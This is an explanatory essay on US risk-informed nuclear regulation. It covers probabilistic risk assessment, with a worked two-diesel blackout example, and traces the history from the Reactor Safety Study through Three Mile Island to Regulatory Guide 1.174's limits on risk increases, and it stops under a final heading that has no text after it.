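# Risk-informed nuclear regulation and probabilistic credit for safety features

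## How reactor risk is calculated and what credit means

Risk-informed regulation uses calculated accident frequencies, together with older engineering rules, to decide what a nuclear plant has to do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, gets these frequencies from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident sequences and calculates how often to expect each one and what it would lead to. Engineers based most of the NRC's rules on experience, tests and expert judgement rather than on PRA, but over about fifty years the agency has used PRA results to add some requirements and loosen others. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose adapting the same tools to advanced AI, where they find current risk modelling fragmented.

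### Decay heat, core damage and containment

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods can stop the splitting almost at once, but the radioactive fragments it leaves in the fuel keep producing heat as they decay. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts still gives off 70 megawatts immediately after shutdown, about 20 an hour later and 10 after a day, and the heat stays significant for weeks or even months. So a plant needs cooling long after it has stopped generating, and the cooling mostly depends on pumps that need electricity.

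If cooling fails for long enough, the water level drops and the uncovered fuel overheats. Core damage is the point at which the fuel could release enough radioactive material to harm the public if it escaped. This point comes before melting, sometimes only shortly before. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that at Three Mile Island in 1979, the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first uncovered. The reactor is surrounded by a containment, which the Code of Federal Regulations requires to be an essentially leak-tight barrier. If the containment stays intact, core damage is a financial disaster for the owner but may do little harm to people nearby.

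### Licensing by fixed rules

The traditional way to license a nuclear plant is deterministic. As the NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) describes it, the regulator assumes that adverse conditions can arise, picks a specific set of accidents (the "design basis events") and requires safety systems that can prevent them or limit their effects. It also requires engineering margin and quality in design and construction. This approach addresses what can go wrong and what the consequences would be, but it considers likelihood only implicitly, in the choice of design basis events.

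Under *Electric Power*, a chapter of the NRC's review plan, reviewers check that a plant can power its response to a design basis event after losing the outside grid and having one further failure in its own supply. A single emergency diesel generator cannot pass this check, but two can if either is able to carry the load alone. Reviewers don't need to estimate how often the grid fails or how often a diesel fails to start.

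Equipment that the plant relies on in these prescribed accidents is legally classed as safety-related. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* applies the term to any structure, system or component that must work during and after a design basis event to keep the reactor's cooling circuit intact, shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or prevent or limit accidents that could expose people offsite to serious doses. This status is expensive because it brings special treatment, meaning quality, testing and documentation requirements beyond normal industrial practice. For less important equipment, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* exempts licensees from many of these requirements, including a formal quality assurance programme, periodic testing and inspection in service, proof that electrical parts can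 survive accident conditions, seismic qualification and reports to the NRC when equipment fails.

### Credit and relief

Credit means counting a safety feature's expected performance when deciding which requirements apply. Under the fixed rules, credit is all or nothing, so the analyst assumes that one diesel generator has failed and that the other will work. In a PRA, credit is a probability, so a diesel generator that starts 95 times in 100 is credited with a 95% chance of starting. A PRA can also credit equipment that has no safety-related status, if there is reason to think it would work. NRC policy since 1995 has been that a PRA should be as realistic as practicable, and Siu and colleagues take this to mean that analysts should not make their estimates pessimistic to cover uncertainty. Whoever makes the decision can openly add caution afterwards.

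Regulatory relief is permission to drop, relax or replace a requirement. It changes the plant's licensing basis, the body of requirements, commitments and analyses on which its licence rests. A licensee who wants relief generally has to argue either that the requirement does little for safety or that something else, for which it claims credit, already provides the protection. The first argument succeeded with the NRC's rule on combustible gas after an accident. PRAs showed that the existing requirements would not be effective in the accidents that contributed most to risk, and the NRC relaxed or removed them for certain types of containment. PRAs have also led to new requirements. In 1988, prompted by PRA findings, the NRC began requiring every plant to withstand a station blackout, the loss of both the grid and the plant's own emergency alternating-current supply, for a set period. A plant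 with two diesel generators could satisfy the single-failure check and still be exposed to losing both.

### Building a small risk model

A PRA begins with an initiating event, the disturbance that starts an accident sequence. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains that the analyst then draws an event tree. Each heading across the top of the tree (a "top event") usually stands for a system that has to respond, and the tree forks there according to whether the system works or fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, which ends with the core either safely cooled or damaged. An NRC course, *Risk-Informed Regulation for Technical Staff*, gives an example that starts with a small leak of reactor coolant. The reactor shuts down properly, but high-pressure water injection fails. The operators then lower the pressure so that the low-pressure pumps can take over,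 but low-pressure injection fails too.

The event tree shows where a system matters but not why it might fail, so the analyst draws a fault tree under each top event. The analyst starts from the failure and works down through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. If several things must all fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, assuming the failures are independent. If any one failure would be enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, as long as they are small.

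Here is a plant simple enough to do by hand. All its numbers are invented.

The plant loses offsite power 0.03 times a year. It has two diesel generators, either of which is enough, and each fails with probability 0.05 when needed. A shared cause disables both with probability 0.002. If neither diesel runs, the operators must restore power from some source before the core overheats, and they fail with probability 0.1.

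The event tree has two headings after the loss of offsite power: do the diesels supply power, and if they don't, does power come back in time? The fault tree under the diesel heading has two branches. One is that diesel A fails and diesel B independently fails as well, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The other is the shared cause, at 0.002. Either branch is sufficient, so the probability of having no diesel power is 0.0025 + 0.002 = 0.0045. (Strictly one should subtract the chance of both branches happening together, which is 0.000005 and changes nothing.)

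| After the loss of offsite power | Calculation | Frequency per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel runs | 0.03 × 0.9955 | 0.029865 | Cooled |
| Both diesels fail, power returns in time | 0.03 × 0.0045 × 0.9 | 0.0001215 | Cooled |
| Both diesels fail, power does not return in time | 0.03 × 0.0045 × 0.1 | 0.0000135 | Damaged |

The last row gives the frequency of core-damage accidents, 0.03 × 0.1 × (0.0025 + 0.002) = 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ per year. This equals one in about 74,000 years, but that figure is not a waiting time. Siu and colleagues point out that for very rare events the average interval is only a theoretical concept. The frequency is useful because it can be combined with other numbers. For instance, over 40 years of operation, it gives this plant a chance of about 1 in 1,850 of damaging its core in this way.

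Analysts can estimate how likely an accident is at a plant that has never had one because they have data on the failures that could lead to it. They pool records, such as those of diesel generator tests and grid outages, across plants and update them as more data arrive. Pooling requires treating the items in the pool as interchangeable. Siu and colleagues consider this approximately valid for components but not for entire plants, which differ too much in design and operation.

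### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause, such as a batch of bad fuel or the same maintenance mistake made twice. In the invented plant, it contributes 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or 44 percent of the total, even though it is 25 times less likely than the failure of a single diesel. An analyst who left it out would report a total of 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year and understate the plant's risk by nearly half.

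The shared cause also limits how much the owner can reduce the total by buying better diesels. Halving each diesel's failure probability to 0.025 cuts the independent branch by three quarters, but the total only drops to about 7.9 × 10⁻⁶. Even if neither diesel ever failed independently, the total would be 6.0 × 10⁻⁶. Adding a third diesel of the same make to the original two, vulnerable to the same shared cause, brings the total to about 6.4 × 10⁻⁶. If the owner instead adds a different kind of generator, which also fails 5 times in 100 but shares no cause of failure with the diesels, the total falls to about 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, nearly ten times lower.

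Federal rules take shared causes into account. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a generator counts as an "alternate ac source" for a station blackout only if it has minimum potential for common-mode failure with the grid connection and the existing emergency supply. The importance of shared causes was an early result of PRA, which Siu and colleagues trace to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first comprehensive PRA of a nuclear plant. Shared causes are still hard to quantify because joint failures are rarer than single ones. A real analyst would have less data to support the 0.002 than the 0.05, and the 0.002 accounts for almost half of the result.

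### From one sequence to three levels of assessment

The example covers one initiating event and one way to damage the core, while a real PRA has thousands of sequences. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage. It gives the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Siu and colleagues collected fairly recent estimates for 61 US reactors, with CDFs from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and a median near 5 × 10⁻⁵. Compared with those totals, 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ from a single sequence would be a substantial contribution.

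Two totals are comparable only if they cover the same kinds of events. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* notes that "internal events" sometimes includes fires and floods inside the plant and sometimes excludes them. A CDF may therefore be low because the plant is safe or because the model omits fires.

A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage. A Level 2 PRA follows each core-damage sequence into the containment to estimate how often radioactive material escapes, how much and when. The condition of the containment's equipment depends on how the accident began. In the two-diesel plant, the blackout that damaged the core has also stopped any electrically driven sprays and fans meant to cool the containment, so it would be wrong to treat the containment as an independent chance to stop the accident.

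The Level 2 result that matters most in US regulation is the large early release frequency (LERF), the expected number per reactor-year of large releases that occur before people nearby can be protected. If we also assume that one in ten of the invented plant's blackout accidents leads to such a release, this sequence adds 1.35 × 10⁻⁶ to the plant's LERF. "Early" is relative to the evacuation, so a release many hours into an accident may or may not qualify. At Fukushima in 2011, evacuation began about 6 hours into the accident and the first release came at about 15 hours. Siu and colleagues count Chernobyl as the only large early release so far, but say this takes some judgement because nobody offsite died of acute radiation effects.

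A Level 3 PRA models how the release spreads beyond the plant, taking account of wind, rain, population and evacuation, and estimates the resulting injuries, cancers and contaminated land. These results are closest to what the public cares about, but most decisions about individual plants are made without them. NRC guidance, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), uses CDF as a stand-in for a neighbour's risk of eventually dying of cancer and LERF as a stand-in for the risk of dying soon after the accident. Both are much easier to compute than the health effects.

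### Using the number in a decision

Suppose the owner of the two-diesel plant proposes testing its diesels less often and expects each one's failure probability to rise from 0.05 to 0.06. The probability that both fail independently rises to 0.0036, and the CDF from this sequence rises from 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.68 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The difference, 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, is the proposal's ΔCDF. ΔLERF is the corresponding change in the frequency of large early releases. Since 1998 the NRC has had numerical guidelines for how large such increases may be.

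Siu and colleagues regard ΔCDF as more reliable than CDF because the before and after figures come from the same model, so many of its errors cancel. This is true of errors in parts of the model that the change doesn't affect, such as the frequency of earthquakes, but not of errors in the parts it does affect. For example, if less testing also lets shared faults go unnoticed, and the common-cause probability rises from 0.002 to 0.003, ΔCDF almost doubles to 6.3 × 10⁻⁶.

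The owner could also buy the unrelated generator described above and ask to remove one of the diesels. With one diesel and one unrelated generator, each failing 5 times in 100, the calculated frequency is 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.0025 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, lower than before. In a risk-based system, where decisions depend only on the numerical result, the owner would be entitled to approval.

In its 1999 white paper, the NRC said it "does not endorse" risk-based regulation of this sort, because PRA results are too uncertain to be the only basis for a decision, particularly as to whether the model is complete. It endorses risk-informed decisions, which weigh the calculated risk alongside other considerations. These include defense in depth, the use of successive layers of protection so that safety does not rest on any one of them, and safety margin, the distance between expected conditions and the point at which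 a component or limit fails. A risk-informed reviewer could still approve the swap, but would first want to know what evidence supports the new generator's 0.05 figure, whether the crew could connect it in time during a real blackout, and whether it shares anything with the remaining diesel. If both draw fuel from the same tank, the calculation must again include a common-cause term.

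## 1975–1995: risk studies become part of official policy

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, published an estimate of the damage a worst-case accident could do, but it had no method for calculating how likely one was. An unpublished 1965 update gave even worse consequences because reactors had grown, so the AEC hired a contractor to put them in context by estimating how likely such accidents were. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history written for the NRC, reports that the contractor's estimates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ accidents per year. The AEC recognized that these numbers were far too optimistic and attributed the error to common-cause failures, in which several parts fail for a shared reason. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update in 1970, the AEC refused but committed to a new study.

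### The Reactor Safety Study

The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They modelled two plants, the largest of each main US reactor type then about to start up. Surry 1 is a pressurized water reactor, which keeps its cooling water liquid and makes steam in a separate circuit. Peach Bottom 2 is a boiling water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel itself.

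Rasmussen's team had expected to rely on fault trees, a technique from the missile and aerospace industries. Fault trees worked well for single systems but badly for whole accidents, in which one system's failure changes what the others have to do, so the team added event trees to handle the sequences of events in an accident. It consulted 77 sources for failure rates, including military and general industrial records. The rates varied so much that the team gave each one a range and carried those ranges through its calculations to the results.

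One of the sequences at Surry closely resembles the blackout in the two-diesel plant. Records suggested that a plant lost offsite power about 0.2 times a year. The backup system that feeds water to the steam generators would then fail with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and nobody would restore offsite power within about an hour with probability 0.2. The product is 6 × 10⁻⁶ core melts per year. The backup system was almost four times as likely to fail without offsite power as with it, largely because Surry's two reactors shared a diesel generator that could serve only one of them at a time. The AEC was already discouraging that arrangement at new sites, and a model of a different plant would not have included it.

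The team also found a weakness that was cheap to fix. At Surry, two check valves in a row kept the reactor's water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, out of an emergency cooling system designed for 600. If both valves failed, the water would almost certainly burst the emergency system's pipes outside the containment. The plant would simultaneously lose coolant, lose the pumps meant to replace it and have an open path to the atmosphere. The team estimated the frequency of this accident at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year, making it a minor contributor to core melt but the main contributor to the largest releases. The operators had no way of noticing if one valve had already failed, and the team calculated that monthly tests would make the accident about 20 times less likely.

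The accident sequences added up to a core-melt frequency of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year for Surry and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for Peach Bottom. The average was 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. For the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. Small leaks of coolant contributed most at Surry. Large pipe breaks, which had dominated safety work until then, were about ten times less likely to melt the core than the leading sequences. At Peach Bottom, the main dangers were failures to remove decay heat or shut down the reactor. A melt there was less likely but would release more radioactivity than one at Surry, because pressure would probably rupture Peach Bottom's smaller containment.

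Bartel notes that these frequencies were higher than people had expected, while the consequences of most accidents were smaller. Rasmussen's team thought the most likely core melt would kill nobody outside the plant. Thousands of deaths required a large release, unfavourable weather and a dense population downwind in the same accident.

### Reactors compared with lightning and meteors

The study's executive summary set reactor accidents beside familiar dangers:

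| Cause of death | Average person's chance per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Falls | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

It also estimated that 100 reactors would have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an accident that killed at least 1,000 people, about the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so.

The comparison had two weaknesses. First, it counted only deaths soon after an accident. Elsewhere in the summary, Rasmussen's team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or thousands in total. The team left out delayed effects because it had no similar data for other kinds of accident. Second, the comparison set counts of actual deaths from cars and lightning against a reactor figure from a model of events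 that had never happened. The summary's charts gave error ranges for the reactor estimates, a factor of five either way on probability, but these also depended on the model.

### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall, whose committee held hearings on the study, complained to the NRC in 1977 that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis and including past critics and defenders of the study. They published their findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

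The reviewers endorsed the method but criticized how Rasmussen's team had applied it. They were certain that the error bands on the core-melt estimate were too narrow, but they could not tell by how much, or whether the estimate itself was too high or too low. They blamed sparse data, poor statistical analysis and the treatment of common-cause failures. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly.

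The study's estimate of earthquake risk depended heavily on an assumption about shared causes. Rasmussen's team estimated that an earthquake of the size the plant was designed for would disable any given safety system with probability 0.001, and that two systems generally had to fail for the core to melt. The probability of losing both would be 10⁻⁶ if the failures were independent and 10⁻³ if one always accompanied the other. Without better information, the team took the geometric mean, about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and allowed an error of a factor of 30 either way. It concluded that earthquakes added almost nothing to the total risk. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced, and had the same doubts about fires and accidents started by people.

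In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama tested the study's assumptions about fire. It burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Rasmussen's team used it to estimate that fires would cause about 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year, or 20 percent of the total from other causes, which the team considered within its existing uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues also saw the fire as evidence that the study overstated risk in one respect, because the operators had improvised a way to keep the core cool and the study gave little credit for such improvisation.

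Some reviewers thought the study's estimates were more likely to be too high than too low. In a document now held by the NRC, regulatory staff who reviewed the 1974 draft judged its accident probabilities generally too pessimistic, though they also wanted it to cover more accidents. Science Applications, Inc. argued in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and could be at most 4 times too low. But the firm had helped to quantify the original fault trees, so it was partly defending its own work. It still agreed with Lewis that the study understated its uncertainty, and put the error bars at 13 times too narrow. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen also agreed on this point.

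There was too little operating experience to test the study's estimate of core-melt frequency. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years at the largest commercial reactors without a core melt. By a standard statistical rule, that record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only frequencies above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that PRA could ever give high confidence in a figure so far below the limit set by experience.

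The reviewers advised using PRA mainly to rank dangers, and relying on absolute probabilities only where there was enough data. They thought the NRC was doing too little of this ranking. The check-valve problem had been dealt with, but the study had also identified small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances that require a shutdown) as important, and the agency's research and regulation did not adequately reflect their importance.

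### The Commission's response

In January 1979 NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) sent Congress a statement accepting the review. In it, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also supported wider use of PRA in its decisions, but newspapers reported the statement as the agency disowning the study.

The accompanying instructions allowed staff to use PRA to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, provided that weak data did not invalidate the comparison. Staff could not use the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. They also had to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study's models and numbers. Under these rules, the NRC could use a calculated frequency to help choose what to work on, but could not grant a licensee relief from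 a requirement on that basis alone.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its normal feedwater supply failed, and the backup pumps could not deliver water because of an earlier maintenance error. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit and a relief valve opened, as designed, but then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and the operators, misled by their instruments, shut down pumps that the reactor needed.

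The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak of coolant made worse by human error, a type of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked as important and that Lewis and colleagues had said the NRC was neglecting. The radioactive release was small, consistent with the team's finding that a melted core need not mean a public disaster. But the accident did not fully test that finding, because the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel. Rasmussen's team expected the containment to fail eventually if the fuel got out.

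The study had not predicted the sequence itself. Its model of Surry did not include operators misreading the state of the plant and turning off pumps they needed. This was partly because Three Mile Island had a different manufacturer's reactor with different steam generators. The model also treated people mainly as a source of failures in testing, maintenance and emergency tasks, whereas an operator who misunderstands an accident can disable several working systems at once.

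The accident did not confirm the study's core-melt frequency either. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of a melt in 300 reactor-years is about 1.5 percent, and at the study's upper bound it is about 9 percent. Including smaller and older reactors would raise both figures somewhat. One accident is weak evidence, but it supports the reviewers' view that the error bands were too narrow more than the view that the estimate was 12 times too high.

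The accident made PRA more influential, even though the Commission had just rejected the method's best-known result. According to Bartel, the NRC's research office started work on earthquakes, fires and human reliability, and the industry began its own programme on severe accidents in 1981. By 1984 the industry's analysts had concluded that the risks were well below the safety goals the NRC was then trying out, and they used this conclusion to argue against new rules.

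### The safety goals

Rasmussen's team had declined to say how much risk was acceptable, which it considered a question for society at large. In a policy statement of August 1986, the NRC answered that nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the other risks that people near a plant already face. The NRC applied this separately to two kinds of death. For the average person living within a mile of the plant, it compared the risk of death soon after a nuclear accident with the risk from all other fatal accidents. It also compared the risk of cancer death from nuclear accidents with the risk of cancer death from all other causes, for people within ten miles.

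To turn the percentages into numbers, one needs the ordinary death rates. The Reactor Safety Study listed about 112,000 accidental deaths in the United States in 1969, when the population was about 200 million. This is 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. The study also gave a normal cancer rate of 17,000 a year among 10 million people, or 1.7 × 10⁻³. With the rounded values of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻³, the goals become:

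- early death: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or 1 in 2 million
- death from cancer: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or 1 in 500,000

Checking a plant against these limits directly would require a Level 3 PRA, so the NRC substitutes a LERF of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for the first limit and a CDF of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for the second.

The LERF limit is based on the fact that almost all early deaths would come from large early releases. A neighbour's yearly risk of early death is therefore roughly the LERF multiplied by the chance that such a release kills that neighbour. If the LERF is 10⁻⁵, the plant meets the goal of 5 × 10⁻⁷ as long as this chance is no more than 0.05. This chance is an average over everyone within a mile, and the wind carries a release away from most of them.

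For cancer, slower and later releases matter too, so the calculation starts from all core damage accidents. If the CDF is 10⁻⁴, the plant meets the goal of 2 × 10⁻⁶ as long as a core damage accident gives the average person within ten miles no more than a 0.02 chance of dying of cancer as a result. This chance is averaged over all core damage accidents, and those in which the containment holds lower it.

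Both substitutes depend on the site and the type of reactor. A plant with many neighbours who cannot leave quickly could meet the LERF limit and still miss the goal for early deaths. A plant whose CDF is right at 10⁻⁴ can meet the LERF limit only if its containment prevents a large early release in at least nine of ten core-damage accidents. The NRC's guidance lists the typical causes of such a release: the containment fails at about the time the core melts through the vessel, valves that should seal the containment stay open, or the release bypasses the containment, as in Surry's check-valve accident.

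In the invented two-diesel plant, the blackout sequence alone causes 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ core-damage accidents and 1.35 × 10⁻⁶ large early releases per year, or 13.5 percent of each limit. The Reactor Safety Study's average of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year is half the CDF limit, but its upper bound is three times the limit. Whether a plant passes can therefore depend on which point in the uncertainty range the regulator compares with the limit.

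The legal minimum for operating a plant is "adequate protection", which the NRC must ensure whatever the cost. The NRC describes the limits derived from the goals as an example of a prudent margin above that minimum.

### A model for every plant

The safety goals were of little use to a licensee without a model of its own plant. Rasmussen's team had applied its results for two plants to 100, but a local feature such as Surry's shared diesel can change the results. In November 1988 the NRC asked every licensee to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. Licensees used PRAs for these individual plant examinations. In 1991 the NRC asked for a second round on earthquakes, fires and other external hazards, for which many licensees used simpler screening methods. The examinations were meant to find weaknesses, not to justify relief from requirements, but they left the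 industry with risk models and people who knew how to use them.

Meanwhile, the NRC was replacing the Reactor Safety Study with a study of five plants, known as NUREG-1150. The new study covered Surry and Peach Bottom, as the earlier one had, and added Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion. The NRC's analysts modelled internal events at all five plants, but external events only at Surry and Peach Bottom. They had about 15 more years of research and operating data than Rasmussen's team. Bartel describes the results as similar overall to those of the earlier study, but says they showed the plants to be somewhat safer.

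The new data led to model changes that both raised and lowered the calculated risk. Analysts added failures that few had recognized in 1975, such as leaks from the seals of the reactor's main coolant pumps, and more ways in which one system's failure could disable another. They also credited operators with more ways to recover before the core was damaged. The improvement in the totals was therefore a net result, and analysts might still discover new failures. NUREG-1150 cautioned readers about any CDF below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year because of the remaining uncertainties in PRA. This warning matters for regulatory relief because a licensee with a very low calculated CDF appears to have the most room for it.

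The NRC also handled review differently this time. It issued a draft in 1989 and then convened an outside committee, which included Rasmussen, to examine it. The final version followed in December 1990.

### The 1995 policy statement

By the early 1990s, NRC staff were using PRA in many decisions without common rules. The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised concerns about how staff used PRA, and the agency set up a working group to write guidance. Experts from outside the group began reviewing its work in October 1992.

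In August 1995 the Commission adopted a policy statement calling for greater use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed. PRA was to complement the deterministic rules and support defense in depth. The Commission also asked for realistic analyses, with the supporting data open to public review. Staff were to account for uncertainty when they used the safety goals to decide whether existing plants needed new generic requirements.

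The biggest change from 1979 was that the Commission now wanted staff to use PRA, where practical, to "reduce unnecessary conservatism" in its requirements, guidance and the commitments that licensees had made. PRA could also support new requirements, but these had to comply with the NRC's backfitting rule, which restricts what the agency can impose on plants it has already licensed. Existing rules stayed in force until the NRC revised them. The Commission expected better safety decisions above all, but also more efficient use of its own resources and less unnecessary burden on licensees.

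A licensee could now argue that a requirement did little to reduce the calculated risk, but under the principle of defense in depth, a low risk estimate would not justify removing a whole layer of protection. Until the 1998 guidelines, the Commission did not say how large an increase in risk it would accept when relaxing a requirement.

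## 1998: Regulatory Guide 1.174 and the exchange of small risk increases for relief

In July 1998 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 to tell licensees how large an increase in calculated risk it would consider in exchange for relief from a requirement. A regulatory guide describes a method that NRC staff will accept, but licensees may use another if they justify it. The staff normally use engineering grounds alone to decide requests that fit their existing positions, so Regulatory Guide 1.174 is most useful to licensees who want something those positions do not allow. In the current version, Revision 3 of 2018, the NRC kept the 1998 risk limits and expanded the guidance on defense in depth.

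The NRC expects a proposed change to satisfy five principles:

1. It meets current regulations, unless the licensee is explicitly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defense in depth.
3. It maintains sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the intent of the safety goals.
5. The licensee monitors its effects by measuring performance.

Only the fourth principle sets a limit on calculated risk. A licensee whose PRA shows no increase in risk can still fail the others. The principle on safety margins, for example, requires the licensee to show that the plant still meets the engineering codes and the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis, or that any revised criteria leave enough room for errors in the analysis and data.

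### How large an increase

The NRC sorts proposed increases by size:

| Increase | ΔCDF per reactor-year | ΔLERF per reactor-year | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it whatever the plant's total |
| Small | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the licensee can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ (CDF) or 10⁻⁵ (LERF) |
| Larger | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

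A change must pass on both CDF and LERF. An increase of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in CDF is very small, but if all the added accidents bypass the containment, ΔLERF could also be 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the licensee would have to show the plant's total LERF. A change that clearly lowers both frequencies satisfies the fourth principle without any calculation of total CDF or LERF.

The NRC explained where the limits came from in the Federal Register notice announcing the guide, *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998). It took the 10⁻⁵ limit on ΔCDF from its backfitting guidelines, under which staff do not usually analyse whether to make licensees fix a safety problem that adds less than 10⁻⁵ to the CDF. The guide lets licensees propose risk increases below the same threshold. This is consistent, but it does not show that such increases are harmless, because the backfitting threshold reflects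 a judgement about which improvements are worth pursuing.

The limit of 10⁻⁵ on total LERF came from NUREG-1150, in which all five plants had calculated health risks well below the safety goals. The staff worked out how far the risks could rise and still meet the goal for early deaths, allowing for accidents during shutdown and, in some cases, external events that the study had not analysed. This gave a LERF of about 10⁻⁵ for the plants closest to the goal. The staff judged that differences between sites were not a large factor and used one value for every plant.

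The June 1997 draft of the guide had no separate category for very small risk increases. The NRC received about 40 sets of written comments on the draft and its companion documents, and some commenters wanted plants with a CDF above 10⁻⁴ to be able to make small changes too. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, worried that applications would cost more to prepare than the relief was worth. The NRC replied that it was not responsible for making applications worth their cost, but it reduced the paperwork and proposed a category for very small increases. Callan (1997), in *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation*, submitted the proposal to the commissioners along with three other unresolved questions, including how to treat uncertainty. The commissioners approved the category in March 1998, although two of the four disagreed with parts of the overall decision,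 according to a voting record (NRC, *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation*, 1998).

*Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998) approved very small increases at any baseline on the condition that licensees tracked the cumulative effect of their changes and the staff monitored it. Otherwise a licensee could make ten changes that each added 9 × 10⁻⁷ to its CDF, raise it by 9 × 10⁻⁶ and never have to show its total.

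Changes can also increase each other's effect on risk. In the two-diesel plant, less frequent testing added 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ to the CDF. A separate change that raised each diesel's failure probability by 0.005 would alone add 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Together they add 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the sum. Ideally, the PRA behind each new application includes the earlier changes. If it does not, the licensee has to list them with their calculated effects, the equipment they affect and any commitments it made to win approval. The NRC sets no separate limit for the running total, but if a plant's CDF appears to be considerably above 10⁻⁴, it wants the licensee to look for ways to reduce risk instead of increasing it.

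### Blurred boundaries and a restrictive policy

The guide's charts have gradual shading, and the NRC's technical staff and managers review an application more closely as its result nears a boundary. The agency describes the lines as "intentionally blurry". It wants to keep its discretion, and it considers PRA too approximate for the numerical result alone to determine a change's category. Some commenters on the draft had argued that a PRA already accounts for uncertainty. The NRC answered that a PRA accounts only for the uncertainties that the analysts have modelled.

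A licensee can therefore argue that a result slightly over a limit should count as under it, perhaps because the model is pessimistic or the change has benefits that the PRA does not capture. The NRC warns licensees who do this to look equally hard for uncounted harms, such as more work for the operators. Under programmes that let licensees approve their own changes, the limits are firm, and a licensee whose result exceeds them has to apply to the NRC.

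The NRC also considered a more permissive scheme that would have guaranteed only adequate protection, the legal minimum. Licensees could then have dropped any requirement beyond that minimum if it did little to reduce risk or cost more than its safety benefit justified. A plant with a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ might have argued for relief that raised its CDF to 10⁻⁴ or higher in one step. Under the guide, the same plant can normally increase its CDF by no more than 10⁻⁵ per application, and only if it preserves defense in depth and safety margins.

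The agency justified the stricter policy by citing the uncertainties and the new safety problems still emerging in a mature industry. In a paper on the draft guides, the NRC (1997) also called small limits prudent until it had experience with the new methods. It acknowledged that the staff was proposing a new use for the safety goals, judging increases in risk against them. In 1990 the Commission had meant the goals to show when a plant was safe enough to need no further improvement. The policy has outlasted the early period of inexperience, and the NRC repeated it in almost the same words in 2002 and 2018.

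### An application from start to finish

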